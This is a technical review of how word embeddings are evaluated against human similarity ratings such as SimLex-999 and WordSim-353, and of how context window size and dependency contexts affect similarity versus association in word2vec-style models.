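Hill and colleagues explained similarity to the raters with examples instead of a definition. They illustrated synonyms with pairs such as *cup* and *mug* and near-synonyms with pairs such as *alligator* and *crocodile*, then contrasted these with pairs that are related but "not very similar", such as *car* and *tyre* or *car* and *crash*. They told raters who were unsure to consider how close the two words were to being synonymous. The instructions did not mention antonyms, but a rater who follows that advice can hardly give *hot* and *cold* a high score.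 The instructions gave no guidance on co-hyponyms either. The advice helps less with these, since *knife* and *fork* are both kinds of cutlery but nobody would confuse them.

Hill and colleagues recruited 500 US residents, all self-reported native English speakers, through Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Each person rated 119 pairs using sliders from 0 to 6, with the pairs shown in small groups so that raters could compare them. At intervals, raters also had to pick the most similar of three associated pairs, for example *bread* and *toast* over *bread* and *butter*. The researchers excluded 99 people, six for failing one of these checks and most of the others for disagreeing too much with the rest. At least 36 raters remained for every pair, and the published scores are their average ratings, rescaled to 0–10.

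The average correlation between two raters was 0.67, compared with 0.61 for WordSim-353. Agreement was highest for adjectives (0.79) and lowest for nouns (0.61). Hill and colleagues suggest that adjectives are easier because many pairs lie on a single scale, such as *freezing*, *cold*, *warm*, *hot*.

The following pairs show how far the ratings depart from association. Rank 1 is the strongest of the 999 pairs in each case.

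| Pair | Rank by association | Rank by similarity | Similarity rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| *student*, *pupil* | 12 | 12 | 9.40 |
| *win*, *dominate* | 364 | 361 | 5.68 |
| *dirty*, *narrow* | 999 | 996 | 0.30 |
| *attention*, *awareness* | 895 | 58 | 8.73 |
| *leave*, *enter* | 89 | 841 | 1.38 |
| *smart*, *dumb* | 92 | 947 | 0.60 |

The last two rows are typical pairs of opposites. Hill and colleagues looked up the SimLex pairs in WordNet and found a standard relation for 382 of them. Synonyms had an average similarity rating of 7.70, co-hyponyms 4.94, parts and wholes 3.93, and antonyms 1.72. Antonyms also had the strongest association of any relation, about twice that of synonyms. A low score on SimLex-999 could therefore mean that a model confuses topically related words with similar ones, or opposites with synonyms, and the overall score doesn't distinguish between the two.

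### The same pairs under a different question

WordSim-353 and SimLex-999 contain different words, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the instructions. Hill and colleagues therefore recruited another 100 people to rate the WordSim pairs with the SimLex instructions. The average rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07. The new ratings correlated with the old ones at 0.76 over the whole list and 0.73 on the similarity subset, but at only 0.38 on the relatedness subset.

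This is the best evidence that the question matters, because the words did not change. (One sentence in the paper says that ratings fell more in the similarity subset, but this contradicts the paper's conclusion and is presumably a slip.) The figure of 0.38 probably overstates the agreement about associated pairs, because the relatedness subset also contains the unrelated pairs. These should get low scores under either set of instructions, which alone would produce some correlation.

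### How models score

In 2014, Hill and colleagues tested three sets of vectors that other researchers had designed, each trained on about a billion words of Wikipedia or somewhat less.

| Vectors | WordSim-353 | MEN | SimLex-999 | 333 most associated SimLex pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 0.623 | 0.300 | 0.098 | −0.037 |
| Collobert and Weston | 0.494 | 0.575 | 0.268 | 0.07 |
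| Skip-gram (word2vec) | 0.655 | 0.699 | 0.414 | 0.26 |

All three did worst on SimLex-999. The vectors of Huang and colleagues, which use the whole document as context as well as nearby words, also did badly on MEN, which measures association. Their poor result on SimLex-999 therefore can't be explained by their capturing association instead of similarity, and something else must be wrong with them.

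The last column covers only the third of the list with the strongest associations. Scores fell here because association no longer helps to tell similar pairs from dissimilar ones. The pairs still vary widely in similarity, from 0.23 for *shrink* and *grow* to 9.80 for *vanish* and *disappear*, so a lack of variation does not explain the drop. With 333 pairs, chance alone moves a correlation by about 0.05 in either direction, so the first two results are barely distinguishable from zero. Skip-gram kept more of its score, and vectors trained on grammatical contexts kept even more.

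Hill and colleagues conclude that association "distracts" the models. That seems right, but their main example is *coffee* and *cup*, and the most associated pairs must also include many antonyms, because people associate opposites strongly. Yet skip-gram scored higher on adjectives (0.48) than on nouns (0.38) or verbs (0.27), although one would expect antonyms to lower its score most on adjectives. With only 111 adjective pairs, the lead over nouns could be due to chance.

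Higher scores followed quickly, and they depended on the training data. On their web page for the dataset, Hill and colleagues list the best results up to 2016:

| Training data | Correlation with SimLex-999 |
|---|---|
| A billion words of Wikipedia (skip-gram) | 0.37 |
| English text with French translations | 0.52 |
| Running text in one language, best result | 0.56 |
| Hand-made databases such as WordNet | 0.58 |
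| Large collections of paraphrases | 0.68 |
| Several sets of embeddings plus two lexical databases | 0.76 |

The top three entries all use material in which a person or program had already recorded which expressions mean the same thing. More text and newer software have not helped as much. The 2025 GloVe vectors from Carlson and colleagues score 0.338, which is lower than skip-gram scored in 2014 with about a twelfth as much ordinary text.

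### Agreement and the human ceiling

Batchkarov, Kober and colleagues (2016), in *A critique of word similarity*, doubt that human ratings of word pairs can support fine comparisons between models, partly because raters disagree. For *tiger* and *cat*, 13 WordSim raters gave scores ranging from 5 to 9 out of 10. Two of the researchers behind MEN each rated all 3,000 of its pairs on a seven-point scale and differed by more than two points on 313 of them. Batchkarov and colleagues also sorted the ratings into two to five bins and computed Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Average kappa ranged from 0.21 to 0.62, while people labeling the sentiment or topic of a text usually reach 0.7 or more.

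This is a fair criticism of individual raters, but a test uses their average, in which personal quirks largely cancel out. The point also bears on what counts as human performance. Hill and colleagues give two figures for SimLex-999. Two raters correlate with each other at 0.67, and one rater correlates with the average of all the others at 0.78. The second figure is higher because only one side of the comparison is noisy. If any two raters correlate at $r$, and all are equally consistent, then one rater should correlate with the average of $n$ others at

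$$\frac{r\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)\,r}}$$

For WordSim-353, with $r=0.611$ and $n=12$, this gives 0.76, compared with an observed value of 0.756. For SimLex-999 it gives 0.81, slightly above the observed 0.78.

The choice of human figure affects what one can claim about a model. Huang and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.713 on WordSim-353, which is above the first kind of human figure (0.611) and below the second (0.756). The best SimLex result in the table above, 0.76, also falls between the two human figures for that dataset. The second figure is the fairer comparison because a model is scored against the average rating. A model can still exceed it, since it measures how well one person predicts the average. On the same assumptions, a model that perfectly predicted what people think on average would score about 0.99 on SimLex-999.

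Batchkarov and colleagues' other statistical complaint, that scores vary with the choice of word pairs, is harder to answer. They trained word2vec vectors on Wikipedia and scored them on 500 random resamples of each list. The correlation on SimLex-999 averaged 0.31 but ranged from 0.23 to 0.39, and on the list of 65 pairs it ranged from 0.50 to 0.87. A lead of 0.02 on SimLex-999, like those papers often report, may therefore not show that one model is better. Such a lead is more reliable when both models are scored on the same pairs, because a hard sample lowers both scores, so the difference between them should vary less than either score does. It is less reliable when the scores come from different papers with different text and settings. Hill and colleagues, for example, give skip-gram's score as 0.414 in one report and 0.37 in another.

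### Words without a context

All these lists show raters two words without a sentence. Batchkarov and colleagues agree with Goldberg that the right kind of similarity depends on the task, and argue that raters therefore have no correct answer to find. For example, *good acting* and *cluttered set* are opposites for a program that sorts theatre reviews into favourable and unfavourable, but nearly equivalent for one that looks for news about the theatre. Scores for the same pair can also differ between lists. *Chicken* and *rice* score 0.14 on SimLex-999 and 0.68 on MEN when both scales run from 0 to 1. Batchkarov and colleagues recommend using word ratings as a quick early check and relying more on tests in real applications.

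Hill and colleagues considered showing raters the words in sentences but decided against it. This would have required far more ratings, and someone would have had to decide how many senses each word has and which contexts represent them. They also argued that the second word in a pair usually shows which sense of the first is meant.

Words with several senses complicate the comparison between human ratings and word vectors. People think of a riverbank when they see *bank* next to *river*, and of a business when they see it next to *loan*. An ordinary word embedding uses the same vector for *bank* in both pairs, which mixes the two senses. Verbs are particularly prone to this problem (one can *count* coins, or *count* as an adult). In 2023 experiments with SimVerb-3500, a list of 3,500 verb pairs with similarity ratings, researchers built vectors from dictionary sentences that illustrate each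 sense. The correlation with the ratings rose, most of all for verbs with many senses. Mixed senses therefore explain some of the apparent failure of embeddings to capture similarity.

### Whether opposites deserve low scores

The same experiments measured how much antonyms lower the correlation between cosines and human ratings. The experiments used ConceptNet vectors, which combine statistics from text with a database of facts about words. Removing antonyms and near-antonyms raised the correlation from 0.572 to 0.675 on SimVerb-3500, and from 0.533 to 0.706 on the verbs of SimLex-999. These opposites made up only about a tenth of the pairs, but people consistently gave them low ratings while their cosines were moderate to high.

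This could be a fault in the test. People who see *hot* next to *cold* may notice the one respect in which the words differ and let it decide the score, whereas cosine treats every dimension the same. There is some support for this explanation, since antonyms come out almost as similar as synonyms when people rate words on one feature at a time instead of giving an overall score. If the test is at fault, pushing *hot* and *cold* apart just to raise a SimLex score would make the vectors a worse record of what the words have in common.

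People who agree that similarity is about substitution can still disagree about which question to ask raters. In *Measuring semantic similarity by Word INterchangeability*, Kliegr and Zamazal (2018) offer new ratings of the WordSim pairs under three sets of guidelines, one repeating the original wording, one asking explicitly for similarity, and one asking whether the words are interchangeable. Their accompanying paper is titled *Antonyms are similar*. "Interchangeable" can mean that a sentence still makes sense after the swap, or that it still means the same. In Sahlgren's sentence about looking very alive, replacing *alive* with *dead* leaves a sentence that makes sense but has a different meaning.

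The SimLex raters were answering something close to the second question, for which 0.60 is a reasonable score for *smart* and *dumb*. But the antonyms make the full list less useful for testing whether a setting separates words that only share a topic. A setting could push *coffee* away from *cup* but leave *hot* beside *cold*, and its score on the full list would improve little. It would help if researchers reported the score with and without antonyms, as the 2023 experiments did.

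## Experiments that vary the size of the context window

The usual advice for training word vectors is to choose a narrow context window for similarity and a wide one for association. Hill and colleagues say this is widely agreed, but they warn that much of the support comes from researchers inspecting their models' output, which is weak evidence. A stronger test is to train the same method on the same text several times, changing only the window, and score each result. Several groups have done this since 2008, and their results support only part of the advice.

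### Neighbours at one word and at ten

Lists of nearest neighbours seem to support the advice to use small windows for similarity and large ones for association. Lebret and Collobert (2014), in *Rehabilitation of Count-based Models for Word Vector Representations*, counted neighbouring words in 1.6 billion words of English Wikipedia and looked up *Baikal*, the lake in Siberia. With a window of one word on each side, the five nearest neighbours were *Mälaren*, *Titicaca*, *Balaton*, *Ladoga* and *Ilmen*, all lakes. With ten words on each side, they were *lake*, *Siberia*, *Amur*, *basin* and *Volga*. The first list would be more useful for finding the names of other lakes, and the second for finding articles about Baikal.

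Their other example shows a weakness of the narrow window. With a window of one word, the neighbours of *special-need* were *at-risk*, *school-age*, *low-income*, *hearing-impaired* and *grade-school*. All of these can come before words like *children*, but having a low income is quite different from having special needs. *Revisiting the Context Window for Cross-lingual Word Embeddings* (Ri and Tsuruoka, 2020) gives a similar case. With a window of one, the neighbours of *typological* include *mechanistic* and *numerological*, which have the same kind of ending but little else in common with it. With a window of ten, they include *typology* and *dialectology*, which belong to the same subject. So a narrow window finds words that can fill the same position in a sentence, and how similar their meanings are depends on how much that position restricts which words can fill it.

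Hershcovich, Toledo and colleagues (2019), in *Syntactic Interchangeability in Word Embedding Models*, tested how window size affects whether a word's nearest neighbours can fill the same slot in a sentence. They trained vectors on English Wikipedia at every window size from 1 to 15, using fastText, a relative of word2vec that also uses the letters inside each word. For 10,651 words that can only be nouns, only adjectives or only verbs, they counted how many of each word's ten nearest neighbours were the same part of speech. With SGNS, widening the window from 1 to 15 lowered the share from 78% to 66% for nouns, from 66% to 39% for adjectives and from 51% to 41% for verbs. The shares for CBOW fell similarly.

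This effect is large and consistent, but it supports only part of the claim. *Coffee* and *cup* are both nouns, so a model could place them close together at every window size and still score well on this measure.

### Sorting words and predicting associations

In *Size Matters* (2008), Peirsman, Heylen and Geeraerts tested the two halves of the advice separately. They used the British National Corpus, which has 100 million words of written and spoken British English, with windows of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 10 words on each side. Each word's vector contained the word's PMI with each of the 5,000 most frequent words in the corpus, excluding those with little meaning of their own.

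To test similarity, the researchers had a clustering program sort words into classes using only their vectors. The nouns named concrete things such as *hammer*, *pear* and *owl*, in six classes (tools, fruit, birds and so on) that the researchers later merged into three. The verbs came in nine classes, later merged into five. Purity, the score in the table below, is the share of a cluster that belongs to its largest class, averaged over all clusters and weighted by cluster size.

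| Window | Nouns, 6 classes | Nouns, 3 classes | Verbs, 9 classes | Verbs, 5 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

A window of two worked best for the six noun classes. Peirsman and colleagues explain that a window of this size usually includes a noun's adjectives and the verbs that take the noun as subject or object. A window of one often misses the verb because an article comes between the two words, as in "drop the hammer". The mistakes at wider windows also fit the advice. *Spoon*, *bowl*, *cup* and *bottle* tended to form their own cluster, sometimes with fruit or animals, and the program occasionally produced something like a kitchen cluster.

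The window of seven seems to have done best with three classes by luck. That model had split the birds and the other animals evenly over two clusters, and the next merger happened to repair that split. The verb results are harder to attribute to luck. Windows of four to seven did best on the five broader verb classes, even though sorting verbs into kinds is a test of similarity. Peirsman and colleagues suggest that a verb's meaning is reflected in all its subjects, objects and adverbial phrases, which are spread over more of the sentence.

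To test association, they took pairs from an experiment in which people had named the first word that a cue brought to mind. For each cue, they listed the 100 nearest neighbours in the model and looked up the rank of the word people had named, or gave it rank 101 if it was missing. The advice predicts that wide windows will do better here, but there were hardly any significant differences between window sizes. The best window, five words, put the associated word at rank 47 on average. (The widest window had a small handicap, since the researchers required more occurrences of each pair as the window grew, and at ten words the model had no neighbours at all for 7% of the cues.)

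The averages don't show that small and large windows do better on different kinds of pairs. Peirsman and colleagues listed the twenty pairs on which a window of one beat a window of ten by the most places, and the twenty on which it lost by the most. The first list tends to pair words with similar meanings, such as *rapidly* and *quickly*, *astonishment* and *surprise*, or *cormorant* and *bird*. The second tends to pair words linked by topic, such as *sill* and *window*, *spend* and *money*, or *leash* and *dog*. There are exceptions, such as *tumour* and *brain* on the first list and *consultant* and *doctor* on the second. Some of the words people name are similar to the cue and others are linked to it by topic, so a model that gains on one kind of pair when its window changes loses on the other.

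The researchers also tried a much simpler method, ranking words by how strongly they occurred together with the cue, without comparing any vectors. With a window of seven words on each side, this put the associated word at rank 30, well ahead of the best vectors. It found pairs like *trafalgar* and *square*, which the vectors with a window of one missed. One would expect this from Sahlgren's distinction between words that occur together and words that share neighbours. Counting co-occurrences directly may therefore be a better way to find associations than widening the window of an embedding.

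Another way to broaden the context is to build a word's vector from the neighbours of its neighbours. These vectors did worse throughout, with a best average rank of 66.5, and did not favour topically related words any more strongly. With a window of one, they still favoured pairs of similar words, like *chat* and *talk*. Topical association seems to come from including words farther away in the sentence.

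### The window a program really uses

Most later experiments used word2vec or programs derived from it, and in these the window that the user sets is only a maximum. For each word in the text, word2vec draws a window size at random between 1 and the maximum $L$. A neighbour at distance $d$ counts only if the draw is $d$ or more, which is true of $L-d+1$ of the $L$ possible sizes. Its chance of counting is therefore

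$$\frac{L-d+1}{L}$$

With a maximum window size of 3, a word two places away is counted with probability 2/3. Lison and Kutuzov (2017), in *Redefining Context Windows for Word Embedding Models*, contrast this with GloVe, which divides by distance and so always gives the word a weight of 1/2. The following table shows how these rules affect a window of ten.

| Weighting | Share of the weight on the nearest word on each side | Share on the nearest two |
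|---|---|---|
| Equal for all ten | 10% | 20% |
| word2vec | 18% | 35% |
| GloVe | 34% | 51% |

On average, a word2vec window of ten reaches only 5.5 words to each side. With the same setting, GloVe puts half its weight on the two nearest words on each side, which are the words a window of two would use. In both programs, the difference between a window of two and a window of ten is therefore smaller than it looks.

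It isn't clear how much this weighting by distance affects the resulting vectors. Lison and Kutuzov also trained SGNS with a rule based on the square root of the distance, which gives the tenth word a weight of 0.78 instead of 0.1. Neither rule was consistently better. But they averaged the results over maximum windows of 1, 2, 5 and 10, and the two rules are identical at a window of 1, so the average could have hidden an effect limited to the widest windows.

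Distance weighting narrows the window, but word2vec also widens it by discarding many occurrences of very frequent words, and all very rare words, before it forms pairs. This brings the remaining words closer together. In "boil the kettle, pour the hot water on the tea", *tea* comes seven words after *kettle*. If the program drops *on* and every *the*, the distance falls to four, and a window of five can pair the two words. Goldberg and Levy note that this makes the similarities "more topical". Discarding words could also help a very narrow window find similar words, since removing *the* from "drop the hammer" puts the noun right next to its verb.

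Lison and Kutuzov's results give Goldberg and Levy only partial support. They trained 192 sets of vectors, half on about 4 billion words of newswire and half on 700 million words of film and television subtitles. For half of each, they first removed all stop words (common words such as *the* and *of*). The average correlation with SimLex-999 stayed at 0.44 for the news and went from 0.41 to 0.42 for the subtitles. If removing the words had made the vectors much more topical, these scores should have dropped. Scores on analogy questions, such as which country goes with Paris if Switzerland goes with Bern, rose clearly, from 0.34 to 0.43 for the subtitles. A city and its country are associated rather than similar, so this gain does offer Goldberg and Levy some support.

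Sentence boundaries also limit the window. Subtitle sentences average 7.3 words and punctuation marks, so a program that stops at the end of the sentence can rarely fill a window of ten. When Lison and Kutuzov let the window extend into the next sentence, the average SimLex-999 correlation for subtitles fell from 0.44 to 0.40. In the news corpus, where sentences average 21.7 words and punctuation marks, the correlation did not change. The nominal window sizes were the same throughout, so this is quite good evidence that more distant context lowers similarity scores. Part of the drop may be specific to subtitles, though, because the next line often belongs to another speaker.

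Ri and Tsuruoka avoided these complications by using fixed windows and discarding frequent words only after forming the pairs. They matched the vectors of two languages to find translations, and their scores rose steadily as the windows in both languages widened from 1 to 20, especially for nouns and adjectives. They think topical vectors are easier to match because texts in different languages share topics. An earlier experiment with fastText found that changing one language's window from 2 to 10 had almost no effect (81.9% correct against 81.3%). Ri and Tsuruoka suspect that random window sizes hid the difference, but that experiment also used about ten times as much text, which could equally explain the small effect.

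*When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) reports no clear trend for either CBOW or SGNS between windows of 5 and 50, on a small collection of 363 descriptions. It also notes that gensim, a widely used implementation of word2vec, treats the window size as a maximum, which comparisons of window sizes have to take into account.

### Scores on similarity and relatedness lists

WordSim-353 mostly measures association and SimLex-999 measures similarity, so if the advice is right, their best windows should differ. Sarkar and Howard (2021), in *Scale-Dependent Relationships in Natural Language*, tested this over the widest range of windows, training CBOW vectors on 124 million words of Wikipedia with every maximum window from 1 to 100, ten times each. The correlation with WordSim-353 was lowest at a window of 1, rose by about 16% to 0.725 at a window of 24, and then stayed nearly level. The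 correlation with SimLex-999 peaked at 0.379 with a window of 4 and then declined slowly.

The best window sizes for similarity and association are far apart, as predicted. But the SimLex-999 score fell by only 0.04, or about 11%, from its highest to its lowest, over a range of window sizes that no one would consider in practice, so a CBOW user who sets the window too wide for similarity lowers the score very little.

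The results are different for SGNS. Hershcovich and colleagues scored both methods on nine lists. The table gives the relative change in correlation for five of them when the window grows from 2 to 15. For example, a change of −20% would lower a score of 0.40 to 0.32.

| List | CBOW | SGNS |
|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353, relatedness subset | +42% | +4% |
| WordSim-353, similarity subset | +13% | −6% |
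| MEN (relatedness) | +9% | −2% |
| SimLex-999 (similarity) | −1% | −20% |
| SimVerb-3500 (similarity of verbs) | +6% | −30% |

CBOW and SGNS both lean more towards association with a wide window than with a narrow one. CBOW does so because it gets better at association while staying about the same on SimLex-999, whereas SGNS barely changes on association and gets much worse at similarity. Widening the window therefore helps CBOW with almost no loss, but mostly harms SGNS. This also explains why Sarkar and Howard, who used CBOW, found only a gentle decline on SimLex-999.

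Hershcovich and colleagues were puzzled by a contradiction in their results, which they left for others to resolve. Both words in a SimLex-999 pair always have the same part of speech, so a model gains nothing on this list by preferring neighbours with the same part of speech. Yet SGNS did better on it with narrow windows, where that preference is strongest. In MEN, highly related pairs share a part of speech more often than unrelated pairs do, so the preference should help, yet CBOW improved as it weakened.

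The results seem less contradictory if grouping words by part of speech is only one effect of a narrow window. A window of two also separates *coffee* from *cup*, which are both nouns, and this improves scores on SimLex-999 but lowers them on MEN. On MEN, CBOW could easily gain more from bringing topically related words together than it loses by mixing in some verbs and adjectives. Why CBOW and SGNS respond so differently to the same text remains unexplained.

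Other experiments agree with the table's SGNS results on SimLex-999. Lison and Kutuzov found that narrow windows scored highest on this list. *Fuzzy paraphrases in learning word representations with a lexicon* (2016) also reports the highest SimLex-999 score for the smallest window, though scores on other lists followed no simple rule. For association, Melamud and colleagues tried three window sizes with skip-gram, and the widest scored highest on the relatedness subset of WordSim-353.

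### Results that go against the advice

Hill and colleagues found the least support for the advice to use a narrow window for similarity. With skip-gram, reducing the window from 10 to 2 brought an improvement they call negligible. With count vectors compressed by SVD, a window of 10 did slightly better than a window of 2. Its lead was largest on the most strongly associated third of the word pairs, where a narrow window should help most.

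Hill and colleagues also changed their paper on one point that people may still quote. In the 2014 preprint, they state that a smaller window helps with adjectives and verbs but not clearly with nouns. They suggest that two words close together are more likely to be grammatically linked, and that such links matter more for adjectives and verbs because these usually describe or connect other things. The 2015 journal version omits this finding from its results. In its introduction, they say there is no evidence that smaller windows help with similarity. In its conclusion, they call the evidence "mixed" and add that the best window depends on the method, the part of speech and how concrete the words are.

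The claim about verbs may still be right for skip-gram. The 30% loss that Hershcovich and colleagues measured on SimVerb-3500 was the largest on any of their nine lists. But Peirsman and colleagues got better verb classes with wider windows. They used a count model, a much smaller corpus and a different task, and any of these could explain the different result. Rating how similar two verbs are takes a finer judgement than sorting verbs into five broad classes, for which a rough idea of each verb's topic may be enough.

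Lebret and Collobert's results with uncompressed count vectors go against the advice to use a wide window for association. These vectors scored best with a window of one word on all three rating lists, including WordSim-353, where CBOW needed a window of 24 words to get its best score. So it would be a mistake to infer a wide window from a good score on an association list, or to assume that vectors with a narrow window will do badly on one.

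### How much of the advice holds

In word2vec and related models, a wider window shifts the vectors towards association relative to similarity. The lists of neighbours, the parts of speech and the rating lists all show this. The evidence for count models is mixed. Individual word pairs in *Size Matters* shifted in the same direction, but Hill and colleagues' SVD scores did not.

A narrower window also gives the program less evidence about each word, so the narrowest window isn't necessarily the best for similarity. When Lebret and Collobert allowed all words as contexts, a word had on average 513 different context words at a window of one and 3,430 at a window of ten. In a small corpus, a window of one may provide too little context to compare words. Ri and Tsuruoka say this is probably why windows of one to three did badly in their experiments, where the languages other than English had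 only a million sentences each. The best window for similarity is then a compromise between having enough context and keeping out information about the topic, which would explain why it was two for Peirsman and colleagues' nouns and four for Sarkar and Howard.

Wider windows can, however, make results worse for rare words. When Ri and Tsuruoka took the two languages' texts from different sources, wider windows improved the matching of frequent words but harmed that of rare ones, especially in French and Russian. They suppose that a frequent word occurs often enough for irrelevant neighbours to average out, while a rare word does not.

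### Antonyms at a narrow window

In *Size Matters*, the pairs that gained most from a narrow window include antonyms as well as synonyms. *Soft* ranked 78 places nearer to *hard* at a window of one than at a window of ten, *old* 70 places nearer to *new*, and *yes* 42 places nearer to *no*. The ranks stop at 101, so *soft* must have been among the 23 nearest neighbours of *hard* at a window of one and outside the nearest 78 at a window of ten. The twenty pairs that gained most from the wide window include no antonyms.

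*Soft* may have moved up the list of nearest neighbours of *hard* mainly because topically related words moved down, so its cosine with *hard* need not have risen. The result is the same for someone who uses the nearest neighbours as substitutes, because the narrow window has removed the harmless wrong answers and promoted the most harmful one, *soft*.

These are extreme cases from a long list, so they are weak evidence about antonyms on average. Sahlgren's test of 38 antonym pairs had the opposite result, with fewer antonyms among the neighbours at the narrowest window. But it used a corpus a tenth of the size, where a window of one may have provided too little context. Neither result is a reason to expect a narrow window to place antonyms further apart.

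Antonyms also affect how to interpret the SimLex-999 scores, because opposites have very low ratings in that dataset. If narrow windows do bring antonyms closer, the 20% difference for SGNS understates how much narrow windows help with pairs like *coffee* and *cup*. Hershcovich and colleagues scored the list only as a whole, so their figures don't show whether this is the case.

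## Experiments that replace word windows with grammatical relations

A narrow window leaves out many topically related words, but it selects contexts by distance alone. It includes any word next to the target and misses grammatically related words if a few other words come in between. Dependency contexts use grammar instead of distance. Each one consists of a word grammatically linked to the target, plus the type of link.

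### From a parsed sentence to contexts

The method needs a dependency parser, which links each word in a sentence to its head, the word it depends on, and labels the grammatical relation between them. In "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope", *discovers* is the head of its subject, *scientist*, and its object, *star*, while *scientist* is the head of its modifier, *Australian*.

Levy and Goldberg turn these links into contexts in two steps. First they collapse the prepositions. The parser links *discovers* to *with*, and *with* to *telescope*, which leaves no direct link between the discovery and its instrument. Levy and Goldberg replace the two links with one, labelled "prep_with". Then they read each link in both directions. If a target word has modifiers $m_1,\dots,m_k$ and head $h$, its contexts are

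$$(m_1,\mathrm{lbl}_1),\;\dots,\;(m_k,\mathrm{lbl}_k),\;(h,\mathrm{lbl}_h^{-1})$$

where $\mathrm{lbl}$ is the type of the link and the exponent −1 marks an inverse link, from a word up to its head. The example sentence has four links and therefore gives eight pairs:

| Target | Contexts |
|---|---|
| *australian* | *scientist*, as the noun it modifies (inverse) |
| *scientist* | *australian*, as its adjective; *discovers*, as the verb it is the subject of (inverse) |
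| *discovers* | *scientist*, as its subject; *star*, as its object; *telescope*, through *with* |
| *star* | *discovers*, as the verb it is the object of (inverse) |
| *telescope* | *discovers*, through *with* (inverse) |

For *discovers*, these contexts include *telescope* and leave out *Australian*, while a window of two does the opposite. In a window, *discovers* is also the same context for *scientist* and *star*, which makes the two nouns' vectors more similar. With labels, *scientist* occurs as something that discovers and *star* as something that is discovered, so the sentence gives them no context in common.

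*Coffee* and *cup* share fewer contexts when grammatical relations replace word windows. In "pour the coffee into a cup", a window of five gives both nouns the context *pour*. A parser makes *coffee* the object of *pour* and links *cup* to it through *into*, so the two nouns get different contexts. In "a cup of coffee", the parser makes each noun a context of the other, but they still have no context in common. Dependency contexts should therefore make their vectors more similar only where the nouns fill the same role, as in "she drank a coffee" and "she drank a cup".

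### Levy and Goldberg's comparison

SGNS needs nothing but a list of pairs, so Levy and Goldberg modified word2vec to accept pairs of any kind. They trained three sets of vectors on English Wikipedia, with a window of five, a window of two and dependency contexts. All three had 300 dimensions and used 15 negative samples per pair. (Vectors with 600 dimensions showed similar trends.) These were the five nearest neighbours of two words:

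| Target | Window of 5 | Window of 2 | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hogwarts* | *Dumbledore*, *hallows*, *half-blood*, *Malfoy*, *Snape* | *Evernight*, *Sunnydale*, *garderobe*, *Blandings*, *Collinwood* | *Sunnydale*, *Collinwood*, *CalArts*, *Greendale*, *Millfield* |
| *Florida* | *Gainesville*, *Fla*, *Jacksonville*, *Tampa*, *Lauderdale* | *Fla*, *Alabama*, *Gainesville*, *Tallahassee*, *Texas* | *Texas*, *Louisiana*, *Georgia*, *California*, *Carolina* |

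With the wide window, the neighbours of *Hogwarts*, the school of magic in the Harry Potter books, are characters and phrases from the same books. With dependency contexts, they are mostly other schools. The neighbours of *Florida* are cities in the state with the wide window and other states with dependency contexts. The window of two gives a mixture. For many words, though, the neighbours hardly change. Those of *Batman* are other superheroes in all three sets.

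Levy and Goldberg also looked up which contexts had the highest dot product with each target. For *Hogwarts*, these included *students* and *educated*, both linked through *at*. "Students at" fits any school, which explains why the neighbours are schools.

To check that such examples were typical, the researchers took the similar pairs and the related pairs from WordSim-353, left out pairs that were both, and ranked the rest by the cosine similarity of their vectors. The dependency vectors were best at ranking similar pairs above related ones, followed by the vectors trained with a window of two and then those with a window of five. The results were much the same on a second list of word pairs, which Chiarello and colleagues made in 1990 for a psychological experiment. When the task was to rank related pairs first, the order of the three models reversed, but this adds little evidence because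 a model that ranks similar pairs high in such a list necessarily ranks the related ones low.

A ranking like this measures whether vectors capture similarity more than association, not how well they capture either. Vectors could do well on it just by getting worse at association, and the dependency vectors did get worse. Levy and Goldberg report in a footnote that these vectors did "dramatically worse" on analogy questions. Gamallo tested the same public vectors in *Comparing Explicit and Predictive Distributional Semantic Models Endowed with Syntactic Contexts*. On 506 questions about capitals and countries, their accuracy was at most 38%, compared with 95% for SGNS vectors with a window of five.

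The usual method for solving analogies looks for a word close to *Portugal* and *Paris* but not to *France*, which finds *Lisbon* only if capitals lie close to their countries. In Gamallo's count vectors, the cosine of *Paris* and *France* was 0.59 with windows and 0.07 with dependencies. The low cosine is appropriate for a measure of similarity, because a city and a country seldom fill the same grammatical role with the same words.

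The SimLex-999 paper gives better evidence that dependency vectors also capture similarity better. It compared Levy and Goldberg's dependency vectors with ordinary skip-gram vectors trained on the same text. The dependency vectors agreed more closely with human ratings on the whole list, and the gain was larger on the 333 most strongly associated pairs. Narrowing skip-gram's window from ten words to two had brought almost no improvement on the same test.

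### Larger corpora, other annotation and Dutch

Melamud and colleagues repeated the comparison on about 10 billion words from Wikipedia, other web pages and newswire. They trained skip-gram vectors with windows of 1, 5 and 10, with dependency contexts, and with a third type of context described below. On the relatedness subset of WordSim-353, the widest window did best, scores fell as the window narrowed, and the dependency vectors scored well below all the window-based vectors. The dependency vectors did best on the similarity subset and on SimLex-999, but on the TOEFL synonym questions they did about as well as the window-based vectors.

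MacAvaney and Zeldes (2018), in *A Deeper Look into Dependency-Based Word Embeddings*, asked whether the result depends on how linguists define the links. They compared Stanford Dependencies, designed for English, with Universal Dependencies, meant to suit all languages. The two schemes disagree, for example, on whether *in* or *Kansas* is the head of "in Kansas". For each scheme, they trained five sets of vectors on 4.3 billion words of Wikipedia. The contexts ranged from ones with no labels to "enhanced" ones with extra links, such as from a verb to a subject that the sentence only implies. The first two columns below give the area under the precision-recall curve for ranking similar pairs above related ones, and the others give correlations with SimLex-999.

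| Contexts | WordSim-353 ranking | Chiarello ranking | SimLex, all | SimLex, adjectives | SimLex, verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram window | 0.617 | 0.543 | 0.264 | 0.368 | 0.135 |
| CBOW, window of 2 | 0.696 | 0.537 | 0.311 | 0.338 | 0.252 |
| Stanford, no labels | 0.790 | 0.741 | 0.382 | 0.507 | 0.256 |
| Stanford, basic | 0.808 | 0.769 | 0.402 | 0.494 | 0.341 |
| Universal, basic | 0.801 | 0.761 | 0.391 | 0.451 | 0.331 |
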